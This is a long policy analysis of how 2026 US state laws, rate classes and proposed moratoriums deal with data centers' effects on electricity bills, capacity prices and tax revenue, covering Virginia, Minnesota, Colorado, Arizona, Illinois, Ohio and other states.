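The Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Center Reform is at the Finish Line* argues that Virginia's usual method of dividing costs by peak-hour use made sense when household heating and cooling determined how much a utility had to build, but that data centers now drive the need for new infrastructure. The council backed SB 339, a 2026 bill that would require Dominion to use a method called "probability of dispatch" in a case before 2028. This method assigns each power plant's cost to the hours when the plant is likely to run,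 and then to the customers who use power in those hours, so customers who use power around the clock would pay more.

They would have some grounds to object to paying more. A utility builds enough plants to meet demand at its peak, and a customer that uses no extra power in those hours is cheaper to serve than one that does. Regulators have argued for decades over how to divide these costs, and every method favors some customers over others.

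### Higher prices across the regional market

Data centers can also raise bills without any new equipment, through the market for capacity. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners offer to be available in a future year, and it pays every plant it selects the same price per megawatt. When demand grows faster than supply, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and it pays the higher price to every plant it selects, including those it would have selected anyway.

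Suppose existing customers need 100,000 MW of capacity at $50 per megawatt per day, so they pay about $1.8 billion a year. New data centers then need another 5,000 MW, and the price rises to $150. The data centers pay about $270 million a year for their capacity, but the existing customers now pay nearly $5.5 billion for the same 100,000 MW. A home that needs 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $110 more a year if its utility passed on the full increase.

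Actual prices have risen even faster. PJM's main capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and then to about $330. In Dominion's area, the price rose more for the year starting in June 2025, to about $444, because the network could bring in only a limited amount of power from elsewhere.

Rising capacity prices affect households in Virginia less than those in Maryland. Dominion owns most of the plants its Virginia customers rely on, so when the price rises, it also earns more from the capacity auction, which offsets much of the extra cost. Maryland's main utilities sold their plants years ago, so they have to buy capacity for their customers at the market price. Krystal Oriadha, who sponsored the moratorium in Prince George's County, Maryland, therefore had a good reason to complain about data centers in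 Virginia.

### When the customer leaves or never arrives

A utility has to start building before a large data center opens. It then recovers the cost over several decades, usually longer than a data center company will promise to stay.

If a utility spends $350 million on equipment for one campus and plans to recover it over 35 years, it has to collect $10 million a year, ignoring interest. If the campus closes after 14 years, the utility has recovered $140 million and still has $210 million to collect. If the campus never opens, it has the whole $350 million to collect. Unless another large customer takes over the equipment, the regulator has to decide how to divide the uncollected amount between the remaining customers and the utility's shareholders.

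A pause on local approvals would do little about equipment that utilities are already building, but it could stop developers from adding more speculative projects to the forecasts. However, if a utility has already built lines for a data center that the pause then keeps from getting permits, other customers may have to cover the cost until the pause ends. SB 843 carries more of this risk than HB 1515, because it would also halt state approvals for projects that local governments have already approved.

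### What the studies found

JLARC's 2024 study supports both sides of the argument. Its consultants examined how Virginia's utilities divided their costs among customers and found that data centers were paying their share under the rates of the time. They also estimated that if demand kept growing, a typical household served by Dominion could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040 for power plants and transmission, not counting inflation.

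The two findings are consistent because existing data centers had covered the cost of serving them, while future ones would need so much new equipment that everyone's costs would rise. An advocate of a pause can therefore accept that data centers have not yet raised bills much through utility rates. But the forecast is less certain than the finding about the past because it depends on how many data centers companies build, what power plants cost and whether regulators change the rates.

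A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew faster. New customers sharing the cost of existing equipment could explain this. But a state's average price can also fall because data centers buy power at lower rates than homes do, even if no household pays less. The study period also ended before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025.

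PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, found a much larger cost in the capacity market. It recalculated the auction for the year starting in June 2025 without data center demand, keeping the supply of power plants the same. Data centers, including those PJM only expected to open, had added about $9.3 billion, or 63 percent of the auction's total cost. The monitor put the extra cost over three auctions at about $23 billion.

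These figures are strong evidence that data centers raised capacity prices, but they may overstate the long-run effect. Without data centers, some owners might have closed old power plants, so prices would have fallen less than the monitor's calculation assumes. PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the supply it could count. Higher prices encourage companies to build new plants, so part of the cost could be temporary if they can build quickly enough.

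Introl cites a PJM forecast that the region will add 5,000 to 7,000 MW of data center demand a year from 2027 to 2032, but only 2,000 to 3,000 MW of new supply. Even with the lowest demand and highest supply in those ranges, demand would outgrow supply by 2,000 MW a year.

According to The Virginian-Pilot (2026), JLARC's study also credited data centers with 74,000 jobs in Virginia and $9.1 billion a year for the state's economy. Most of that came from construction, so a long pause would do more economic harm in Virginia than in a state like Maine, where no large construction industry depends on data centers yet. Crews could keep working on approved projects for a while under HB 1515, but they would have fewer projects to work on under SB 843.

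### Dominion's new rate class

In November 2025, the SCC approved a separate rate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest customers. It takes effect in January 2027 and applies to customers that need at least 25 MW and whose average power use is more than 75 percent of their peak. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay each year for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60 percent of the generating capacity, even if they use less.

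To illustrate the minimums, suppose a data center reserves 500 MW but uses only 100 MW, and that at full use it would pay $40 million a year for lines and $80 million for power plants.

- If it paid only for what it used, it would owe a fifth of the total, or $24 million, leaving $96 million uncovered.
- Under GS-5, it would owe $34 million for lines and $48 million for power plants, leaving $38 million uncovered.

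The minimums therefore cover well over half the gap. They also discourage developers from reserving power they may never need. Consumers Energy's contracts in Michigan last a year longer than Dominion's 14 years but apply only to much larger customers. Dominion's contracts would still end with a large balance unpaid on equipment that takes 35 years to pay off.

HB 503 would have stopped utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households. Its sponsor, Delegate John McAuliff, a Democrat from Fauquier County, had campaigned on the issue. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, cited GS-5 as a reason not to pass the bill. Virginia Business reported that Appalachian Power also opposed it and that lawmakers put it off to 2027.

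Riley's argument is only partly right, because GS-5 and HB 503 address different problems. A minimum payment ensures that a data center pays its bill, but it doesn't determine whether the bill is high enough. In the earlier example, the campus that added $400 million could pay its $220 million bill in full every year and still raise costs for everyone else.

Lawmakers tried to address this with SB 253, sponsored by Senator L. Louise Lucas, a Democrat from Portsmouth. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *Data Centers*, the bill originally would have raised rates for data centers and other large users by about 15 percent and used the money to lower other customers' rates. The increase would have applied to customers that needed 25 MW or more and to smaller ones that used power very steadily, so some factories would have paid more too. In the version that passed, the SCC decides whether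 to shift more costs onto large users, according to the Henrico Citizen's *Data center bills dominated this year's General Assembly*.

How much this helps households depends on the SCC. Development Docket (2026), a website that follows such cases, points out that the commission will decide what a "fair share" means, and that data centers can afford more legal help in rate cases than consumer advocates can. The commission may well reach a good decision, but as of December 2026 households can't count on one.

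Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), which is part of the state budget, data centers pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028. A 100 MW data center running at full power would owe about $9.6 million a year. According to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia budget creates new electricity consumption tax* (2026), the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million in a year, and the budget kept data centers' sales tax exemption. The revenue goes to the state, so it will lower electricity bills only if lawmakers spend it that way.

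### New Jersey's credit for reducing other people's demand

New Jersey is also in PJM and, like Maryland, relies on the market for much of its power, so high capacity prices reach its households fairly directly. Its 2026 law, A796, creates a rate class for large users. According to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026), the law also lets data centers reduce their capacity obligation, the capacity they must pay for, by funding energy efficiency and storage for other customers. McGuireWoods calls this arrangement the first of its kind.

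A data center that adds 100 MW to the peak could pay for insulation, efficient air conditioners and batteries that reduce other customers' peak demand by 30 MW. The region would then need only 70 MW of additional capacity. If all the data centers in the earlier auction example did the same, they would add 3,500 MW instead of 5,000. If the price moves in proportion, it would rise to $120 instead of $150, and other customers would save more than $1 billion a year.

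Dominion's minimum payments protect customers if a data center leaves or uses less power than it reserved. They don't address capacity prices the way New Jersey's credit does, which is most useful when a data center stays and uses a lot of power. A state could reasonably adopt both.

The credit works only if the savings are real. If a data center gets credit for an air conditioner a household was about to replace anyway, it pays for less capacity while the region needs just as much. New Jersey also can't control the regional price alone, because data centers in Virginia and Ohio bid it up too.

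Pennsylvania, another PJM state, has tried a more direct way to make developers pay. McGuireWoods reports that Governor Josh Shapiro, in an August 2026 order, asked developers of data centers above 25 MW to pay all the capital costs of the power plants and lines they need. Developers that won't commit to the order's terms must get every local approval before the state's environmental agency starts its review. In the campus example, the developer would pay the full $400 million for new equipment, however the regulator divided the remaining costs.

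### Would better rates make a pause unnecessary?

If rates made data centers pay for the equipment they needed, and keep paying after they closed, other customers would have little reason to object to new power lines on grounds of cost. Some would benefit from having another large customer share the cost of the existing grid, and a pause would deprive them of that benefit.

Virginia's GS-5 rate class starts in January 2027, but the State Corporation Commission has not yet decided how much of the total cost large users should pay. A short pause while it decides would make sense, since a data center may operate for decades under whatever terms it gets at the start. HB 1515 would suit this purpose fairly well because it would end by July 2028. SB 843 would last until 2030, and the work on rates alone would hardly justify a three-year pause.

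The stronger case for a longer pause is that the region is short of power. Even perfectly fair rates wouldn't add generating capacity, and if supply stays as tight as PJM expects, capacity prices will remain high for everyone. A pause in Virginia would give supply time to catch up, but only if developers didn't build in Pennsylvania or Ohio instead. Those states share the same capacity market, so Virginia could lose the tax revenue and construction work while its customers still faced much the same regional price. Customers would gain most from a pause if transmission limits again made capacity more expensive in Dominion's area than elsewhere.

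Stopping approvals in 2027 would also barely change demand before the end of the decade, because several years can pass between a county's approval and the day a data center starts drawing power. Until then, prices depend mostly on data centers that are already operating or have local approval, which HB 1515 doesn't cover. SB 843 could affect prices sooner by halting connections.

Lawmakers also considered HB 1151, a more targeted bill that would let a utility delay service to a new customer when the grid lacked the generating or transmission capacity, starting in July 2027. BillTrack50's *HB1151* (2026) shows that the bill moved from one chamber to the other in February 2026 but does not show final passage. Unlike a statewide moratorium, the bill would delay data centers only where power was short. But it would leave the decision to utilities, which earn a return on what they build and so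 have an incentive to expand the grid instead of making customers wait. In Texas, by contrast, McGuireWoods reports that Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to all new data center grid connections on August 3, 2026, until the grid operator and the utility regulator had completed an audit.

Some of Perry's constituents would want a pause even if their bills went down. When a developer pays the entire cost of a transmission line, the line may still run past a school or across a farm. Those residents care about how many new lines the state needs and where they go, and neither GS-5 nor New Jersey's law gives them a say in that.

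## Minnesota, Colorado and other states where pause bills stalled

Virginia lawmakers can return to HB 1515 in January 2027 because they carried it over from 2026. Most other statewide pause bills died in committee. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026) counts at least 14 states where lawmakers had tried by mid-June to pass a moratorium. Only the bills in Maine, Vermont and New York passed both chambers, and the governors of Maine and Vermont vetoed theirs. Proposals in eight other states died without a floor vote, including a Missouri bill that covered only St. Louis.

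Legislators did pass milder measures. By June 14, 16 states had enacted 30 data center laws, 10 of them mainly to protect households from higher electricity costs. Oklahoma's pause bill died, but the state now requires data centers with a peak demand of 75 MW or more to pay the full cost of their utility service. Maryland's pause bill also died, but lawmakers changed how the state divides grid costs in the same session. Legislators could vote for these laws to respond to angry constituents without stopping construction.

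That probably explains part of the moratoriums' failure, but it can't explain all of it, because the milder 2026 bills in Minnesota and Colorado also failed.

### Minnesota's bill gets no hearing

In February 2026, State Senator Jen McEwen of Duluth, a member of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), the state's Democratic party, told a rally at the Minnesota Capitol that she wanted to pause new data centers for two years. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4298* (2026) would bar state and local governments from issuing any data center permit until one year after the state's utility commission sends lawmakers a report on the industry. The report would be due by July 1, 2027, but the commission could take until January 1, 2028. The pause could therefore last until January 2029, longer than the Rockefeller Institute's list implies, because the list omits the year after the report.

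The commission would study how much electricity, water and metal data centers use, how customers use them, and where developers could build them with the least disruption to homes. It would also have to consult tribal governments, take public comments at least twice and check that any outside contractor had no ties to a data center developer. The extra year, which New York's Act does not include, would give lawmakers a session to act on the findings.

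The bill would have stopped new permits, so Meta could have kept building its hyperscale data center in Rosemount, south of Minneapolis, unless it needed another permit. The bill posed a greater risk to the more than a dozen other projects that developers had proposed around the state.

McEwen said on April 22 that her bill had not had a committee hearing, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *Earth Day Rally Reiterates Need for Data Center Moratorium*. The Minnesota Legislature's official record, *HF 4888* (2026), shows that the House version did not reach the energy committee until April 9 and that the only later action was five more members signing on as authors. Lawmakers adjourned in May.

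MPR News' *At Minnesota Capitol, pushback from unions, industry halted new regulations* (2026) reports that a much smaller proposal, which would have stopped local officials from signing nondisclosure agreements about proposed projects, also failed despite support from both parties. Business groups strongly opposed it, arguing that such agreements are a normal part of early negotiations. Another failed proposal would have made data centers apply for their own water permits instead of using a city's. McEwen's bill therefore failed partly because unions and industry wanted no new rules in 2026, not just because it was drastic. Their reason, which many legislators could accept, was that Minnesota had only just passed some.

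### The bargain of 2025

Minnesota's 2025 data center law exempts large data centers from sales tax on computer equipment and software for 35 years. In return, they must pay construction workers prevailing wages and pay the state an annual fee of $2 million to $5 million, depending on their peak demand. The bill passed the House 85–43 and the Senate 40–26, according to the Minnesota House's *House OKs legislation to regulate data centers* (2025). Its Republican sponsor, Representative Greg Davids, called it the building trades' top issue of the year.

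The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 12--H.F.No. 16* defines a data center as a facility designed for a load of 100 MW or more, and McEwen's bill borrows that definition. Chapter 12 gives the utility commission until December 15, 2026, to define a class of very large customers for each utility. When the commission reviews a contract with one of these customers, it must consider how to assign the customer's full costs to that class and protect other customers from paying for equipment the customer abandons. Virginia has sought the same protections through its GS-5 rate class. How well they work in Minnesota will depend on the commission's orders.

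The water rules are weaker. They apply to data centers that would consume more than 100 million gallons a year, about as much as 1,000 households use at the rate Oracle assumes in New Mexico. The state must make sure that developers of these data centers have "reasonably considered" ways to save water, such as closed-loop cooling, but developers don't have to adopt any of them. The law also keeps a developer's early exchanges with the state about water supplies confidential, which adds to the secrecy of the nondisclosure agreements that residents complain about.

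Tom Dicklich, who heads the Minnesota State Building and Construction Trades Council, told MPR News that the 2025 rules hadn't "even kicked in" and that the state should see how they worked before adding more. He was right about the timing, since the deadline for the new customer classes still had not arrived in early December 2026. But that timing also supports McEwen's case, because a short pause would keep the next projects from going ahead before anyone knows what they will have to pay. Dicklich's argument for waiting is stronger on electricity than on water or secrecy, where the 2025 law leaves gaps that waiting won't fix.

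### What the building trades stand to lose

Dicklich also argued that Minnesota should take the data center jobs because it has labor standards and skilled crews. "They're going to build them somewhere," he said. Unions in Colorado made the same argument, saying that Wyoming and Utah, which encourage data centers, were getting the jobs and recruiting Colorado workers to fill them, as TSS Colorado's *Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards* (2026) reports.

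Davids predicted "thousands of jobs" from the 2025 law but gave no breakdown. Three projects in other states give a better idea of how the work divides between construction and operation:

| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Construction jobs for each permanent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn Street, Monterey Park, California | More than 200 | Up to 26 people on site over a day | About 8 |
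| Paper mill in Jay, Maine | More than 800 | At least 100 | About 8 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | About 4,400 in October 2026 | 750 full-time | About 6 |

These numbers come mostly from developers and from officials who favored the projects, and only Project Jupiter's construction jobs exist so far. The Saturn Street figures also describe two versions of the design. Still, the ratios are similar enough to show that a data center employs more people at one time during construction than during operation.

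The ratio understates the importance of the permanent jobs, which last longer. If construction at Jay took two years, 800 workers would do 1,600 years of work, and a permanent staff of 100 would do the same amount in 16 years. The two kinds of work might eventually be worth about as much to the town.

Members of a construction union need another building to work on when they finish one, so their income depends on a steady supply of new projects. The people who build data centers would bear almost all of the lost income from a two-year moratorium, which would cost the staff of existing data centers nothing. This helps explain why the building trades fought the pause even though the 2025 law had already given them the wages they wanted.

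How much they would lose depends on whether developers would wait or leave. Representative Athena Hollins, a DFL member who voted against the 2025 law, calling it a tax break for billionaires, argued that data center companies wanted Minnesota's climate and clean energy and were "coming here regardless". If she is right, the state could impose stricter rules, and perhaps a short pause, without losing much work. But Minnesota was already offering a tax exemption, so it is impossible to tell from the projects there whether developers would come without one.

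Sarah Mooradian of CURE, an advocacy group that supported the pause, objected to how the jobs argument affects towns. Without statewide rules, she said, local governments compete to offer developers the best deal, "and it's not the best deal for the community." A town that needs jobs can't easily refuse terms that the next town might accept. This is a good argument for statewide standards, but it doesn't require a moratorium, because the state could apply standards to projects without stopping them first.

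McEwen's bill would have produced better evidence by requiring the utility commission to report how data centers affect local employment, how much income tax their workers pay and how much revenue the state gives up in tax breaks.

### Minnesota tries again in 2027

McEwen plans to reintroduce the moratorium in 2027. She will need to change its dates, because if the bill passed in May 2027, the commission would have only weeks until the report's first deadline, or about seven months with the extension. Data center opponents also plan to push for tougher rules on the largest projects.

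Minneapolis's data center moratorium expired in November 2026 with no new rules in place, according to McBride (2026), in *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*. The city council had passed a data center ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and supporters lacked the two-thirds vote needed to override him. MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026) reports that the council would make another attempt in December.

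A statewide pause could end the same way. Under McEwen's bill, permits would resume a year after the report whether or not lawmakers had agreed on new rules, so opponents would only have to wait. Colorado's planned moratorium has the opposite design and follows a session in which lawmakers could not agree on any rules.

### Colorado's two rival bills

In 2026, Colorado's legislature debated regulation and tax breaks for data centers rather than a pause. Senator Cathy Kipp of Fort Collins and Representative Kyle Brown of Louisville, both Democrats, sponsored the Colorado General Assembly's *Large-Load Data Centers* (2026), or SB 102, which environmental groups backed. The bill would have applied to new data centers with a peak load above 30 MW and to expansions of the same size. It would have required operators to sign contracts of at least 15 years to pay for the equipment they needed, and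 barred utilities from offering them discounted rates.

From 2031, operators would also have had to obtain enough renewable electricity to match their annual use. Under that rule alone, an operator could have bought a year's worth of electricity from solar farms while gas plants kept its computers running at night. The bill therefore would have required Colorado's utility commission to decide by June 2030 whether operators could match their use in every hour. If they could not, the commission would have set the highest feasible percentage.

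One clause would have barred utilities from connecting a large data center unless they ensured that the new load would not increase their greenhouse gas emissions or make service less reliable. This could have stopped some projects about as firmly as a moratorium, because a utility short of clean power might have had to turn data centers away for years.

The rival bill, HB 1030, came from Representative Alex Valdez of Denver and had industry support. It offered data centers exemptions from sales and use taxes for 20 to 30 years. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers reject environmentalist-backed effort to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that, to qualify, a company would have had to invest $250 million within five years and create jobs paying at least 110 percent of the average local wage. The bill did not specify how many jobs. Governor Jared Polis wanted to attract data centers, which affected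 how both sides negotiated.

Labor groups and environmental groups are two of the Colorado Democrats' main constituencies, and they wanted different bills. Each sponsor moved toward the other's position. Valdez circulated a 58-page amendment in April but could not find a compromise, and on May 7 he asked a House committee to end his bill. The committee agreed, 11–2, according to the vote record for the Colorado General Assembly's *Data Center & Utility Modernization* (2026). Kipp then rewrote her bill to include tax exemptions. Only two companies a year could have won an exemption, in a competition judged on clean energy, water efficiency, job quality and community benefits.

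Kipp sent the new version to lawmakers the weekend before the session's last three days. Several senators told her that was too late for such a large change, and on May 11 she asked her own committee to end the bill, which it did, 9–0. The lopsided votes are a poor measure of how many legislators opposed either bill, since both sponsors had already given up. Senator Lisa Cutter, who chaired the committee, found it "troubling" that Colorado now had neither incentives nor guardrails.

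That outcome favored developers whose land already had the right zoning because, with no state rules, they could build without a review of the effects. In Denver's Elyria-Swansea neighborhood, CoreSite was building a data center less than a block from a park, a health clinic and housing for older people, with plans for 14 backup diesel generators. The city council never voted on it because the site was zoned for industry. But companies that wanted a tax break also had reason to be disappointed, and cities soon began to make the industry's position worse.

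### How many Colorado towns have paused

The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in June that Denver, Jefferson County and Longmont had moved to limit data centers within a few weeks, partly because the legislature had failed to act. By late November, at least 18 cities and towns had passed moratoriums, according to a Colorado Municipal League count cited in The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026).

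The figure is plausible but hard to check. The Colorado Municipal League's *Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter article from September 1, lists only eight places: Alma, Broomfield, Denver, Lochbuie, Monument, Palmer Lake, Paonia and Woodland Park. Either ten more places acted in three months or the list was incomplete. An incomplete list is quite possible, because the league was still asking its members to report what they had done.

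The league represents cities and towns, so its count leaves out most counties. FAS's *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* lists moratoriums in six of the state's 12 most populous counties. Two of those, Denver and Broomfield, are also cities. Adding the other four (Jefferson, Larimer, Weld and Boulder) to the league's 18 gives at least 22 local governments with moratoriums, assuming all the pauses were still in force.

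Local restrictions in Colorado vary widely. Monument and Palmer Lake adopted six-month pauses, while Lochbuie adopted a five-year pause, which looks more like a refusal than a planning period. Longmont banned hyperscale data centers outright. Larimer County has extended its pause to February 25, 2027, though it had received no site-specific application when it explained the decision.

Denver, which already has about 50 data centers, stopped new ones until May 21, 2027. Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026) reports that a working group of residents, utilities, unions and companies should make recommendations by May, and the city council would consider the resulting rules in the summer. On that schedule, the moratorium would expire before the council votes, so Denver will have to extend it or risk the gap that Minneapolis now has.

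Aurora, by contrast, rejected a moratorium in August and began work on stricter operating standards instead. That month, Douglas County approved a $19 million tax rebate for a data center in Parker, southeast of Denver. When one county subsidizes a data center and others nearby refuse them, developers have an obvious place to go. Mooradian worried about this competition in Minnesota.

### What Phil Weiser has promised

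The Colorado Coalition for a Livable Climate, an environmental alliance, responded to the failure of SB 102 by demanding stronger measures. Its *CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026), published in July, called for a statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers until Colorado had enforceable rules, and for local moratoriums or bans until then.

Representative Junie Joseph, a Democrat from Boulder, is drafting a bill for the session that opens in January 2027. It would pause new hyperscale data centers until lawmakers enacted comprehensive rules to protect communities, water and affordable energy. Joseph voted with the majority on the committee that ended Valdez's bill.

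Her pause would last until Colorado's lawmakers agreed on rules, so it could not run out early, as Minneapolis's did. But it could last a very long time, because lawmakers have failed in more than one session to agree on those rules. Anyone who preferred the pause to the rules would have a reason to block an agreement. Adding a final date would limit this risk, but then the pause could run out before the rules were ready, which was McEwen's problem.

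Governor-elect Phil Weiser, a Democrat, said after the November election that a bill regulating data centers would be among the first he wanted to sign, and that it should protect customers from higher electric bills. He has not gone as far as Joseph. Axios reported in August that he opposed a statewide ban but supported more openness about water and energy use, and wanted developers to help add new clean power to the grid. Signing a temporary pause would not contradict his opposition to a ban, but he has not promised to sign one.

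He is also open to tax incentives in places that are losing coal plants, such as Pueblo and northwestern Colorado, as long as the towns want data centers. That is close to the compromise Kipp offered in May, and it might win over some of the building trades. Kipp herself doubts that tax breaks will be popular in 2027. She and Brown have kept talking to unions, developers and Weiser's staff, and they plan another bill based on their failed compromise. Kipp also expects a rival bill with incentives, although Valdez has reached his term limit and can't sponsor it.

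Slevin (2026), in *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers*, expects the legislature to consider everything from a moratorium to tax incentives. Kipp and Brown's bill seems more likely to pass than Joseph's, because it starts from a text that both sides have already negotiated over and fits what the new governor says he wants. If it passes, the case for Joseph's pause would be much weaker.

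### Georgia, Oklahoma and South Dakota

Republican-controlled legislatures did not pass pauses either. Georgia's HB 1059 died without a floor vote, though many local governments in the state adopted their own pauses.

In Oklahoma, a bill sponsored by a member of the Republican majority also died. SB 1488 would have paused the largest data centers while regulators studied their effects on water supplies, electricity rates and property values. MultiState reported in March that the bill had missed important deadlines.

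South Dakota legislators introduced two bills for a one-year pause, SB 232 in the Senate and HB 1301 in the House. The sponsor of HB 1301, a member of the minority party, presented it as a planning tool, not an attempt to block development. Neither bill reached a floor vote.

Lawmakers passed two other bills in March. MultiState says SB 135 bars the state from limiting local governments' power to regulate or ban data centers. ION Analytics says it protects residents from higher costs or utility shortages caused by data centers. The law may do both. The other bill, HB 1038, directs the state's utility commission to determine the cost of serving data center customers.

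South Dakota therefore left the choice to its cities and counties and asked regulators to deal with the bills, which matches what each can control. The state gave up the chance to halt projects statewide while the commission did its work, though a later legislature could still do that by changing SB 135.

### Michigan, Pennsylvania and the Carolinas

In mid-June 2026, pause bills were still in committee in Michigan, North Carolina and South Carolina. None had become law by August, when News From The States described New York as the only state with a broad moratorium.

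- **Michigan:** HB 5594 and HB 5595 would pause approvals until April 2027. Even if lawmakers passed them in December, the pause would last only about four months.
- **North Carolina:** HB 1189 does not appear on the Rockefeller Institute's June list, which is one more reason that counts of states differ.
- **South Carolina:** ION Analytics lists HB 5286, while the Rockefeller Institute lists H 5526, so there may have been two bills.
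- **Pennsylvania:** The Rockefeller Institute listed HB 2533 as introduced by June 8.

All four legislatures work in two-year terms, and unfinished bills lapse when a term ends. Pennsylvania's term ended on November 30, and the other three states begin new terms by January 2027. Lawmakers in these four states who still want a pause will have to introduce a new bill, unlike the sponsors of Virginia's HB 1515.

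## Arizona, Illinois and Ohio suspend tax breaks

While most statewide pause bills were stalling, Arizona, Illinois and Ohio stopped offering new data centers a valuable tax break, though companies could still build there. Ohio's governor acted on May 27, 2026, and Illinois's governor on June 5. Arizona's legislature put a three-year halt to the tax break in the budget it passed that June.

### What a sales tax exemption is worth

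A company that buys a server normally pays sales tax on it, or a "use tax" if it buys the server from another state. A data center exemption waives both. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) finds that at least 38 states offer data centers tax incentives, most commonly a sales tax exemption. Fourteen states also exempt the electricity data centers use, and 11 reduce data centers' property tax.

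The exemption is worth so much because servers are expensive and companies replace them often. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and replaces them every five years at the same price. At 6.25 percent, the rate Illinois uses to value its exemption, the tax on each purchase would be $62.5 million. Illinois grants exemptions for up to 20 years, enough to cover the first purchase and three replacements.

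| Rule | Purchases the company pays tax on | Tax over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for 20 years, as in Illinois | None | Nothing |
| Exemption for 10 years, as in Arizona | The second and third replacements | $125 million |
| Exemption for the first purchase only | All three replacements | $187.5 million |
| No exemption | All four | $250 million |

Washington State chose something close to the third row. Its legislature ended the exemption for replacement equipment, according to a comparison of state programs in the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report*. A state that does this can still attract a new data center with a tax break but collects tax for most of the center's life.

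Lawmakers in at least 28 states proposed changes to their incentives in 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) gives the same number but says the bills would "end or curtail" the benefits. That is probably too strong, because the North Dakota council says many of the bills only added conditions. The council names seven states that considered full repeal: Arizona, Connecticut, Georgia, Maryland, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Virginia. Four others, including Colorado, considered creating new incentives.

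### Arizona's three-year halt

Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, voted for the exemption as a state senator in 2013. She later wanted to repeal it but had to settle for a suspension in her budget deal with the Republican-controlled legislature.

According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1861*, the Arizona Commerce Authority, which certifies data centers for the tax exemption, can't accept applications from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2029, and no new data center can qualify during that time. The suspension then ends automatically. Data centers already certified keep their exemption, according to KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026), and developers could still apply under the old rules until June 30. The legislature adjourned on June 13, so developers had about two weeks' notice.

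The Arizona Joint Legislative Budget Committee's *House and Senate Budget Bills As Engrossed* estimates that the halt will bring in $12 million in its first year, $19 million in its second and $26 million in its third, a total of $57 million. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that lawmakers expected about $38 million a year, twice the committee's average. The committee's figure is safer to use because it comes from the state's own budget analysis.

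The committee's $57 million estimate is less than the tax on the single $1 billion purchase in the example above, yet Hobbs told ABC15 that Arizona had 86 data centers planned or under construction, in addition to nearly 98 in operation. The estimate is low either because most of the equipment that companies will buy by 2029 is for data centers that already have the exemption, or because the committee assumed that many new projects would go elsewhere. Representative David Livingston, who chairs the House budget committee, did not think the freeze was a significant policy change, and the estimate mostly supports him, at least for the next three years.

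### Illinois pauses new agreements

In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, first asked lawmakers to pause the incentive. MultiState reports that the speaker of the House said such a bill had far too little support, and the regular session ended without one. On June 5, Pritzker directed the state's commerce department to stop processing new agreements starting July 1. *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements* (Miller, 2026) reprints his press release, which gives no end date and says the state will honor existing agreements, including any signed before July 1.

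The department's annual report shows that 34 data centers had agreements at the end of 2025. Their owners had promised to invest $10.7 billion and create 731 permanent jobs, and the department valued their exemptions at $667 million, or about $910,000 per job. The department's valuation may be too low, because companies have invested more than they promised. The University of Illinois School of Labor and Employment Relations reports that companies planned to spend $8.1 billion on the 27 projects approved by the end of 2024 but had already spent $15.7 billion, which put the value of those projects' exemptions at about $983 million. The department's valuation also leaves out servers that companies buy after their first five years.

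Neither total measures how much the pause will save, because all of these data centers keep their exemptions. The seven agreements the department signed in 2025, which it valued at about $160 million, are a better guide. If companies kept building at that rate without the exemption, each year of the pause would bring the state roughly that much in extra tax, collected over several years.

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members wire data centers, objected that the exemption is a law the legislature has never repealed. "No governor — Democrat or Republican — is a king," the union said in a statement. Its objection has merit because the department's report also gives July 1, 2029, as the last date for issuing exemption certificates. If the pause lasted until then, the program could end without a vote.

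Pritzker presented the pause as temporary while he and lawmakers negotiated a broader law. He wanted data centers to pay for their own clean energy, obtain water permits, and accept power cuts when the grid is short of electricity. Environmental groups had already proposed similar rules in a bill called the POWER Act. On December 2, *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026) reported that talks had broken down during the fall veto session, a short sitting after the regular session. The last chance to pass the bill is a January session before newly elected lawmakers take office, according to *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026).

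### Ohio's billion-dollar exemption

In 2025, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, vetoed an attempt to end the exemption. He paused the exemption after Signal Ohio reported how quickly its cost had grown. The state had expected to give up $136 million in fiscal 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but Argus Media's *Ohio governor pauses data center tax breaks* (2026) puts the actual cost at more than $1 billion.

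That figure is plausible. Fortune reports about $37 billion of data center investment in Ohio over 2024 and 2025, or $18.5 billion a year. Ohio's state sales tax is 5.75 percent, so if companies had owed tax on all of that spending, the state would have collected about $1.06 billion a year.

DeWine directed the chair of the Ohio Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new requests while a legislative committee studies data centers, according to his press release, which Hometown Stations (2026) published in May. The authority had one request left to consider at its June 1 meeting. The pause has no end date, and DeWine leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep it.

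| | Arizona | Illinois | Ohio |
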